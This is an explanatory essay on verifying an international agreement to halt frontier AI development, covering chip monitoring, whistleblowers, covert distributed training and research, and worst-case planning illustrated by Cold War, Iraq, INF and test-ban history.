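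The sensors would let inspectors compare the total computing time on an owner's chips with the time needed for the declared work. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work needs only 6.5 million, the owner has to explain the remaining 0.7 million. But if the total is accurate only to within 5 percent, inspectors could miss work equivalent to 500 chips running continuously. Baker and colleagues therefore think such checks suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computation.

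When Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, none of the technical layers was ready for use against a determined state. They found the security record of existing chips mixed at best, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also published in July 2025, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but probably could after about five years of serious work. The AI Futures Project expects suitable monitoring equipment within one or two years. Inspectors could begin the simpler work of counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study. They could also confirm that chips are switched off, which gives strong assurance but leaves the owner's expensive hardware idle.

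The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They depend on people and need little new technology, and large AI projects involve many potential sources. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Both lists omit many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that states may struggle to find covert projects even with satellites and other intelligence. They hope that some participants would report a project because they feared superintelligence.

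A participant is much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the secret, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of 287 people reveals it is 1 − 0.995²⁸⁷, or about 76 percent. With 50 people, it is about 22 percent. A government could also select loyal staff and watch them closely, which would lower every participant's chance of revealing the secret. As AI systems take over more of the work, a project may need fewer people who could talk, though people would still have to build and run the data centre.

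Satellites and inspections of suspicious buildings are less useful against a training run spread across many sites, because no single site stands out. Baker and colleagues think the six layers could still work if the sites contain AI chips and either inspectors can track those chips from the factory or the chips themselves block forbidden work. If the run used thousands of ordinary consumer devices, the three technical layers would fail, because they monitor AI chips. The layers that depend on people could still work, since such a large network would probably need many accomplices.

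| Layer | Evidence it provides | Small sites with AI chips | Consumer devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of computations | Could work | Undermined |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Could work on chips that inspectors can trace | Undermined |
| Physical sensors | Power use, compared with declared work | Could work on chips that inspectors can trace | Undermined |
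| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from participants | Could work | Could work |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts or admissions | Could work | Could work |
| National intelligence | Human sources and communications | Could work | Could work |

This problem is more urgent if dispersed training is practical at large scale. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in July 2026, the largest successful dispersed run had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading models. The same article cites an AI Futures Project estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume that developers will learn to spread training over several data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must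 cover small data centres as well as large ones.

MIRI found a gap in its own draft when a researcher simulated training dispersed across many sites. It responded by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, which it says would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit them. The cost figures come from a simulation that extrapolates beyond the scale of any experiment. The conclusion about secrecy also depends on governments having already found most of the world's chips.

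### Why research is harder to see

A large training run leaves physical evidence, but the research behind it may leave very little. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the technical innovations used in two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. About two thirds of the innovations needed less than the 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, so MIRI estimates that strict chip controls alone would affect only about a third of such innovation.

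This may overstate how far a small covert team could get. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. To find out which ideas were worth using, the team would eventually need more chips. If it used monitored chips, inspectors could compare its training code with a list of approved methods and notice anything new. They could not do this if the team used hidden chips.

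Researchers may be easier to watch than their experiments. Scher, of MIRI, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced AI, but thinks far fewer may be critical. Scher guesses that if the top 500 stopped work, progress in algorithms would fall to a third of its present rate. Making the research illegal would also discourage many people and most investors. Scher suggests that total effort might drop to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

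These arguments weaken as AI systems take over research, which Scher notes leading companies are already trying to automate. A covert project that now needs scarce experts as well as chips might later need only chips and a capable model. AI systems are easy to copy, and intelligence officers cannot follow them home or interview them as they can people. If inspectors know where the systems are running, however, they can monitor them more intensively than employees, with fewer legal and ethical objections.

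Scher lists 28 possible measures for verifying restrictions on research. Seventeen of them, such as automatic code reviews, resident auditors and checks on what AI models are doing, concern declared organisations or chips. Only eight address covert projects directly. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective of these eight, and identifies secret data centres as the hardest problem.

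Inspectors also need to know what counts as forbidden research. MIRI has not settled on a workable definition, and Scher leaves open where the boundary should lie. A method that makes a customer-service model cheaper to run might also help someone build a more dangerous model. If the rule is unclear, inspectors could find the work and still disagree about whether it was a violation.

### Combining several methods

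Since every method can fail, most proposals use several at once. Suppose three methods each detect half of all violations, independently of one another. The chance that all three miss a violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so together they detect 87.5 percent. If they all miss the same violations, the total remains 50 percent. If they tend to miss different ones, the total can exceed 87.5 percent.

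Detection methods that look independent may share a weakness. Suppose each of three methods has an 80 percent chance of catching a careless violator but only a 20 percent chance of catching a careful one. If half of all violators are careless and half are careful, each method catches half of violators overall. Together, the three methods catch 99.2 percent of the careless violators and 48.8 percent of the careful ones, for an average of 74 percent. A government worried about a capable rival should pay more attention to the 48.8 percent figure than to the average.

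Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent. This is more plausible for a technical layer and a human one than for two layers of the same kind. Good counterintelligence could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign spies at the same time, and a flaw in how inspectors locate chips could weaken all the technical layers. But trying to defeat one type of check can expose a violator to another. For example, a state would need engineers to tamper with chips, and any of them could become a source.

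An additional detection method helps most against the kind of cheating that inspectors are least likely to catch. In the earlier example, inspectors caught 95 percent of attempts to misuse declared chips and 50 percent of attempts to use hidden ones. Adding an independent method that catches half of attempts to misuse declared chips would raise the detection rate for those chips to 97.5 percent, but a cheater would still choose hidden chips and face a 50 percent risk of being caught. Using an equally effective method on hidden chips instead would raise that risk to 75 percent.

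Using more methods can also produce more false alarms. If each of the three methods wrongly accuses a compliant state 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Governments could treat the evidence as serious only when at least two methods agree, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 0.7 percent. But the chance of detecting a real violation would then fall from 87.5 percent to 50 percent, the same as with one method alone.

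## Why do security establishments plan for the worst case?

Even if inspectors would catch most violations, a government has to decide what to do about the ones they might miss. The defence ministry, armed forces and intelligence agencies that advise it often prepare for the most dangerous thing a rival could be doing, even when they think something else is more likely.

Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that American intelligence officers during the Cold War believed underestimating the Soviet Union could bring disaster and defeat, while overestimating it would only lead to unnecessary military spending. Policymakers should have decided whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but nobody asked them directly. Intelligence officers sometimes made the choice themselves by leaning towards the worst case they found plausible.

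They also spent nearly all their effort on what Soviet forces could do, which was easier to observe than what Soviet leaders intended. American agencies watched Soviet troops gather before the interventions in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and around Poland in 1980 and 1981, when no intervention followed. They could not say beforehand in any of these cases whether Soviet leaders would order the troops in. Intentions can also change faster than forces. A country that stops training AI models but keeps its chips and researchers could start again under a new leader or in a crisis, so its rivals have reason to plan around the capacity it keeps.

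Institutional interests can also push estimates toward the worst case. Air Force intelligence gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s, and for thirty years it dissented from most of the official estimates that doubted the Soviet Union was seeking decisive superiority. Garthoff thinks such interests influenced the CIA least. Officials may also fear being the ones who said there was nothing to worry about. According to Arms Control Today, a US Energy Department analyst later said that, just before the 2003 war, the department had not wanted to declare that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

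### Choosing by the worst outcome

Suppose a government has signed an agreement to stop training more capable AI and is deciding whether to hedge by keeping a reserve of researchers and equipment, so that it can catch up quickly if its rival turns out to have cheated. The government loses 5, on an arbitrary scale, by keeping the reserve. If the rival runs a covert project, the government loses 100 without a reserve and 25 with one, including the 5 for the reserve.

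| Loss to the government | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 100 |
| Reserve | 5 | 25 |

A planner who chooses by expected outcome weights each loss by its probability. If there is a 2 percent chance that the rival is cheating, the expected loss is 2 without a reserve and 5.4 with one, so the planner does not keep a reserve. At 10 percent, the expected losses are 10 and 7, so the planner keeps one. The two choices are equally good at 6.25 percent.

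A planner who considers only the worst outcomes compares 100 with 25, and so keeps the reserve whether the chance of cheating is 10 percent or one in a million. No government can follow this rule strictly and still sign arms agreements, because no such agreement has ever offered certainty, but the rule describes a strong tendency.

A planner who weighs probabilities makes the same choice as a worst-case planner if the possible loss is large enough. If an unprepared government would lose 10,000 to a covert project instead of 100, the reserve is worth keeping once the chance of cheating exceeds about 0.05 percent. A government that expects a successful cheater to gain permanent dominance can therefore weigh the probabilities carefully and still act like a worst-case planner.

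The result of the worst-case rule also depends on which outcomes the planner considers. The table leaves out the possibility that the rival notices the reserve, abandons the agreement and starts a race that ends in an AI catastrophe. If that outcome counted as a loss of 1,000 and could happen only if the government kept a reserve, a planner following the same rule would choose to have no reserve. Garthoff finds a similar omission in the Cold War estimates. With rare exceptions, American estimators did not consider that the Soviet threat might partly be a reaction to what the United States was doing.

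### What should finding nothing show?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is running a covert project, and that inspectors would find such a project 80 percent of the time. In 1,000 situations like this, the rival would be cheating in 100, and the inspectors would miss 20 of those projects. Leaving false alarms aside, they would report finding nothing in those 20 cases and in the 900 where the rival was not cheating. A search that finds nothing should therefore lower the government's suspicion from 10 percent to 20 in 920, or about 2 percent.

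If the government starts with a suspicion of 50 percent, the inspectors miss 100 projects and correctly find nothing 500 times, so a report that they found nothing should lower its suspicion to 100 in 600, or about 17 percent. In the reserve example, a planner who chose by expected outcome would stop hedging at 2 percent but continue at 17 percent. Two governments that agree completely on how good the inspectors are could therefore still react differently to the same report.

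A worst-case planner would keep hedging in both cases, because cheating would still be possible. The planner may also doubt the 80 percent figure, especially if the rival is good at keeping secrets. If inspectors would find only 20 percent of covert projects, a search that finds nothing lowers a 10 percent suspicion only to about 8 percent, still high enough to justify the reserve. This doubt is reasonable, and better inspections could reduce it.

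Planners are harder to answer when they take a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Team B, a panel of outside experts that challenged the official US estimates of Soviet forces in 1976, reasoned this way about submarine detection. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to find American missile submarines without listening for them, such as by detecting their magnetism or wakes, but American intelligence had not seen a working system. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) described this absence as difficult to understand after so much effort, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems. According to Garthoff, no such threat ever appeared.

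Team B had a better argument on the same subject. The official estimate gave the Soviets little chance of success within ten years, but it also described American knowledge of their research as seriously deficient. Team B objected that the chance was not zero. Poor information is a good reason to consider a wider range of possibilities, but it doesn't make the most alarming one more likely.

Finding no evidence of cheating is a reason for more suspicion only if that result is more likely when a rival is cheating than when it is complying. This could happen with AI if a country's leading researchers all stopped publishing in the same month, since their silence might suggest that they had joined a secret project. But finding an empty building usually suggests compliance, because an honest government's buildings are at least as likely to be empty as a cheater's.

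### Soviet missiles and Team B

American intelligence made large errors in both directions during the Cold War. The table compares some of the forecasts Garthoff discusses with what the Soviet Union eventually had. ICBMs are intercontinental ballistic missiles, and the Backfire was a medium-range bomber.

| Forecast | Number expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, forecast in 1955–57 | 700–800 | No more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
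| ICBMs by mid-1961, forecast in 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1970, forecast in 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Backfire bombers by 1984, forecast by Team B in 1976 | 500 | 235 |

The forecast of 500 ICBMs belonged to the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that alarmed Americans after the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Analysts had little information, so they relied on assumptions that leaned towards the worst case. They also disagreed about why the Soviets almost stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems, while the Air Force thought it worked so well that the Soviets were already deploying it. Satellite photographs in 1961 helped to settle the matter by showing that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of ICBMs.

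Estimators then made the opposite mistake. From 1963 to 1968 they repeatedly forecast too few Soviet missiles because they assumed Soviet leaders would be satisfied with enough to deter an attack. Even the Air Force, in its dissent from the 1964 estimate, expected no more than 900 by 1970. In this case estimators would have done better to pay less attention to supposed Soviet intentions and more to what Soviet factories could build.

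Those underestimates contributed to the alarm of the 1970s and to the creation of Team B. Its organisers deliberately chose members who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, and gave them twelve weeks at most. Team B mainly accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. It argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the needs of the civilian economy would not restrain their military spending.

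Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, always by overstating the danger. When Team B was describing a relentless build-up, Soviet leaders had just reduced the rate of military spending, and they did not raise it again for nine years. A less severe Senate committee report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, accepts the idea of outside review and some of the technical criticisms, but objects that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only part of the range of opinion.

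Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy, whose *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat. The paper argues that mirror-imaging and some of the other faults Team B identified still weaken American assessments of adversaries. Garthoff agrees that mirror-imaging was a problem. For example, American estimators long failed to understand why the Soviets built so many medium-range missiles, because the estimators saw Europe as a secondary theatre. But correcting for mirror-imaging requires evidence of how the rival actually thinks, and Team B often supplied the most threatening interpretation instead.

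The worst case may also matter less than planners suppose. In the 1970s, many Americans feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American ICBMs in a first strike. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), argues that even if the Soviets had gained this ability in theory, they would probably have got no real political benefit from it, because the result of an attack was so uncertain and the remaining American forces so powerful. A covert AI project might likewise give its owner no usable advantage.

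Overestimates also cost money. At a U.S. Congress hearing in the 1970s, a speaker for the committee complained that the country had spent heavily on closing gaps that proved unimportant or never materialised.

### Iraq before and after 1991

In November 1990, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had thought. The agencies had put too much weight on the lack of evidence, since they were unlikely to detect such a programme even if it existed.

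The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, describes how this surprise shaped later judgements. In 1997 the agencies had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce material for a bomb, but six years had passed since the war, and they could not be certain whether it had already started. By October 2002 most of them had concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. They also believed that it had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of either and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

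Much of the case that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme rested on its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes were the same size and material as those of a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They treated even contrary evidence as a sign of a weapons programme, so almost nothing could have changed their minds.

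Analysts also built one uncertain judgement on another. They based an estimate of up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its capacity to make such weapons. One senior analyst recalled that the chemical weapons specialists had been coming to think that Iraq had little. Then an informant made up a story about mobile biological weapons plants, and the specialists reasoned from it that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

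The WMD Commission accepts that analysts had reason to suspect Iraq at first. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. He continued to obstruct inspectors even after he destroyed his stockpiles, because he wanted to look strong as well as to get sanctions lifted. The commission faults the analysts for turning their suspicion into a presumption that Iraq had to disprove. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements, but some analysts said that the approaching war had. Knowing that American troops might soon face these weapons, they leaned further towards the worst case. The 2002 estimate did not disclose this. By contrast, a CIA paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda described its method as an aggressive search for connections.

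The shock of 1991 cannot fully explain American assessments of Iraq, which the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found were generally cautious and accurate until they changed dramatically in 2002. It also found that the UN inspectors had been broadly right, despite having little time and few resources. In early 2003 the inspectors' reports increasingly diverged from what British intelligence believed, but according to War on the Rocks, nobody asked Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to reconsider. A later British inquiry said that the new information should have prompted a review. Inspectors can reduce a government's fear of cheating only if the government is willing to revise its estimate when they find nothing.

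Hidden programmes do exist, as the Soviet Union's illegal work on biological weapons shows. But an analyst who always expects concealment will be right about such programmes and wrong about countries like Iraq in 2002, and may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

### Assumptions about AI

Some American officials already assume that China is hiding its most advanced AI. Michael Kuiken sits on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress established. In May 2025 he said he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He cited the sudden progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier that year. That unpleasant surprise, like the one in Iraq in 1991, had made it seem prudent to expect more.

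Kuiken's suspicion is easier to defend without inspections than it would be under a treaty, because outsiders are less likely to find a hidden project. But if "at all times" included the period after thorough inspections, no inspection result could reassure him. The commission had already recommended a programme to build artificial general intelligence, on the model of the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Kuiken dismissed the worry that this might start an arms race, saying one was basically under way. He was one commissioner and was not stating US government policy.

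Chinese officials have a similar idea called bottom-line thinking, which means preparing for the worst outcome while working for a better one. Xi Jinping used the phrase at a meeting of China's National Security Commission in May 2023, and added that officials should also think about extreme cases. Bottom-line thinking is a general principle of Chinese security policy, so it does not show what Chinese leaders believe about secret American AI projects.

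In the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese scholar Dong Ting observes that when trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear. Dong is writing about fake videos, which the Chinese or US government might mistake within hours for an operation by the other. An unexplained data centre could cause the same reaction, though governments would usually have more time to investigate it.

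In the same collection, Qi Haotian argues that the United States and China both invest more in military AI because they fear falling behind, and that each sees the other's new systems as pressure to do more. They could "win the race but lose security." Qi thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which two states that only want to be safe frighten each other by arming. Each country also hopes that AI will change the balance of power in its favour, so the other has some grounds for suspicion.

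### When hedging looks like cheating

An agreement on AI would not end these suspicions. A government that feared a breakout might keep its best researchers together, store spare chips and plan how to restart large training runs. A covert project would need the same people, chips and plans, so a rival that discovered them could not easily tell whether they were a precaution or part of such a project.

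Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that China is cheating and then discovers a reserve of this kind, and suppose every cheater would keep one. If American analysts think 60 percent of honest governments would also keep a reserve, their suspicion should rise only to about 16 percent. If they think only 10 percent would, it should rise to about 53 percent. The two governments could therefore prevent some alarm by agreeing in advance on what reserves each may keep, and by declaring them. However, a permitted reserve would also shorten the time a cheater needed for a breakout.

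Defensive preparations caused similar confusion in the Cold War. The Soviet Union spent heavily on air defences that seemed unable to stop American bombers. Some American analysts could not see why and guessed, wrongly, that one system, the SA-5, could shoot down missiles. According to Garthoff, the Soviets were also defending themselves against the air forces of Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Team B notes that Air Force intelligence rejected the official view of the SA-5 in the 1975 estimate. By then a treaty strictly limited missile defences, so an ordinary air defence system could look like a violation.

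A hedge can also make cheating more likely. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 2 percent chance of cheating lost 2 on average if it had no reserve. Suppose its rival discovered a reserve and became so suspicious that the chance of cheating rose to 30 percent. The government would then lose 11 on average with the reserve. Its planners might take the rival's behaviour as proof that they were right to hedge.

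### A supervised shadow project

Governments could also work together to estimate what a covert project might achieve. MIRI discusses this idea in response to critics of its draft agreement, who say that halting advanced AI development would leave everyone "flying blind" about what a cheater could do. International authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they expected a covert project to have. They would use its progress to estimate how far a real cheater could have got. The project would become more useful over years or decades, as older estimates became less reliable. A joint project would also be less likely to look like cheating than a reserve that one country kept for itself.

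The objection is that the authorities might build what the agreement is supposed to prevent. MIRI's author compares this to chasing a ghost off a cliff, since the covert project they were trying to match might not exist. If international supervision made it safe to develop superintelligence, there would be little reason for a ban. MIRI thinks supervision would reduce the risk of losing control of the AI, but not to an acceptable level. But the author also compares the idea to ordinary security work, in which organisations pay people to attack their own systems and find the weaknesses first. The author takes no firm position and would leave the matter to negotiators.

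The authorities could stop the shadow project before it reached a dangerous level, but they would need to know where that level was. They would also have to keep its methods secret, because any improvement it discovered could help a real cheater, and decide how many chips to give it. Given MIRI's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, a worst-case planner would insist on the higher figure. That would make the project far more dangerous to run, and its results would show what a rival could do with chips the rival might not have.

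## How much certainty have governments demanded in past arms agreements?

The United States and the Soviet Union tended to plan for the worst, but they still signed several arms agreements during the Cold War. American officials acknowledged to the Senate that some violations could go unnoticed. They wanted confidence that they would notice a violation large enough to matter in time to respond. Americans argued for decades about how large a violation had to be to matter and how early they needed to detect it.

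### From foolproof control to adequate verification

Under the first American plan for nuclear disarmament, which Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946, an international authority would take over atomic energy in stages, and the United States would give up its weapons only once a working system of control existed. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up methods of enforcement afterwards. *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the physicist Allan Krass's 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the long dispute that followed. Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without control, while Soviet officials regarded inspection without disarmament as spying.

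By 1950 President Truman was demanding "foolproof" measures with on-site inspection, according to Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In 1961, just after agreeing with the Soviet Union on principles for general disarmament, the United States insisted on checking the weapons a country kept as well as the ones it destroyed. The Soviet Union refused. The American worry was reasonable, since watching a country destroy a hundred missiles doesn't reveal how many it has left. Similarly, watching a country register a million AI chips wouldn't reveal how many it had left unregistered.

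Reconnaissance satellites made a less demanding standard possible because they let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos and submarines without sending anyone in. Negotiators wrote treaties based on what the satellites could detect. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, counted launchers instead of warheads because counting warheads would have required inspections that the Soviet Union would not allow.

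Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, the United States considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, in time for an effective response. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that violations small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, while those large enough to affect the military balance would be detected in time.

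The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, estimated the chance that the United States would fail to notice a new Soviet weapon. After the initial research, the weapon would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, and the four chances were independent, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. The chance of noticing something before deployment began would be 87.5 percent. The paper treats 50 percent as a pessimistic figure and adds that a major weapons programme took at least ten years, which left plenty of time to respond.

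The standard could be hard to defend in public, because a violation can cause a political crisis without being militarily significant. Under one proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosives, verification would have been adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. Production at that rate was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. A country that already had tens of thousands might have been no less safe as a result, but Brown expected a president who called such verification adequate to end up on the front page of the New York Times.

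### Effective verification and the INF Treaty

In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration changed the US standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective." Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, said the administration would no longer restrict negotiations to what satellites could see. It would decide which limits mattered and then ask for whatever monitoring they required, including measures to prevent ambiguous situations. Krass thought the new word was mostly symbolic, because no treaty can remove all ambiguity and officials would still have to decide how much to tolerate.

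The Reagan administration had to defend its standard when it asked the Senate to approve the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A week after the signing, Paul Nitze, the president's special adviser on arms control, explained in a speech that if the Soviets exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States had to be able to detect it in time to respond as necessary. A declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), reproduces the speech. Officials have often repeated the standard since, adding that the response must come early enough to deny the violator the benefit of the violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives much the same definition.

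Nitze told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 January 1988 that no verification system could guarantee that the Soviets had no missiles hidden in their vast territory, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* reported the next day (Belcher 1988). He added that they could keep a militarily significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and that it would become steadily less reliable. He had explained why in an earlier speech. The Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without American intelligence noticing. The right to inspect any place at any time might have offered more assurance, but the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right.

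This definition makes the speed of the response as important as the speed of detection. Suppose a violator needs 24 months to turn a few hidden missiles into a useful force, and the other side needs 12 months to respond. If the other side detects the violation after 9 months, it finishes responding with 3 months to spare. If it detects the violation after 15 months, its response comes 3 months too late. A government can therefore make verification more effective by preparing to respond faster, as well as by improving its intelligence.

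Before the Senate voted on the INF Treaty, American agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets had. The Soviet government declared 650 SS-20s, the missiles that worried Western Europe most. Senator Jesse Helms cited Defense Intelligence Agency data that suggested there might be 300 more. Paul Nitze replied that the Soviet figures were, on the whole, within the range of American estimates. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and no hidden force of SS-20s was ever found.

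The Soviet Union had destroyed its own SS-23 missiles, which had a range of about 500 kilometres, by the end of 1989. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had some, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet Union had supplied them before it signed the treaty and had not told the American negotiators. Soviet officials said that the missiles belonged to their new owners, which were not parties to the treaty. The US government accused Moscow of bad faith. There were only a few dozen missiles, too few to change the balance of power in Europe, so they did not show that verification had failed by Nitze's standard. But the case showed that inspectors can count weapons accurately in one country and miss those it has sent to another. A state that signed an AI agreement might likewise send chips to data centres in a country that had not signed.

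Russia later violated the INF Treaty more seriously. It developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and deployed it in several battalions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States began raising the matter in 2013 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) links the violation to the end of on-site inspections, which the treaty allowed only until 2001. Continued inspections might have deterred Russia, but inspectors entitled to visit old SS-20 sites might not have seen a new missile elsewhere.

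### Numerical goals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has set numerical standards, whereas American officials used terms such as "significant" and "in time". It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, or 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Its traditional goal is to detect diversion of this amount within one month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is in spent reactor fuel, and one year if it would need further enrichment. These periods roughly match the time a country would need to make the material into bomb components.

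In planning inspections, the IAEA has commonly aimed for a 90 percent chance of detection where it wants high assurance and 20 percent where it accepts low assurance. Even the higher goal leaves a one in ten chance of missing a diversion. The goals also apply to material that a country has declared, while a government that fears a covert project is more worried about sites it doesn't know about. Ifft (2014) points out in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, for example, that a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

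### The test ban

In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva outlined a way to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests, using seismometers on the parties' territory and instruments to detect radioactivity. Further research showed that underground tests would be harder to monitor than the experts had expected, according to Corden.

Nuclear explosions shake the ground, but so do earthquakes and mining blasts. Analysts can rule out most earthquakes because they are too deep or in an implausible place for a test, and they judge the remaining events by comparing types of seismic waves. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce more shear waves. These differences are harder to see in smaller events, which are also far more common. In the early 1960s seismologists could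 not always tell a small test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites.

Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley observes that neither came from seismology. Suppose there were 100 ambiguous events a year, three of them secret tests, and inspectors chose among the events at random. The chance of visiting at least one test would be about 9 percent with three inspections and 20 percent with seven. Inspectors could have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but seven inspections would still have fallen far short of certainty.

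The two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work and about other parts of the treaty, and they did not agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that summer prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side needed to inspect the other's territory. It permitted underground tests, and both countries carried them out for more than 25 years afterwards.

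Americans also argued about whether a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called cavity decoupling. If the cavity is big enough, the explosion pushes on the walls too gently to crush the rock, and much less energy travels away as seismic waves. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, a cavity weakened the signal about seventyfold. At that rate, an explosion of 1 kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, would look like one of about 14 tons. But the tester would need suitable rock, and would have to dig the cavity unnoticed and stop radioactive gas from leaking out. The cavity's volume would also have to grow in proportion to the size of the explosion. Opponents of a test ban could emphasise the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters could emphasise the practical difficulties. Daley takes this example from Nancy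 Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher treats the muffling problem as real but finds that the evidence could not settle how much it should count.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 avoided the problem of small explosions by limiting underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration at first rejected this treaty and a companion agreement over concerns about verification. It began negotiating new verification terms in 1987, and the Senate approved both treaties in 1990, according to Congressional Research Service (2008). In this case, better monitoring helped overcome the objection.

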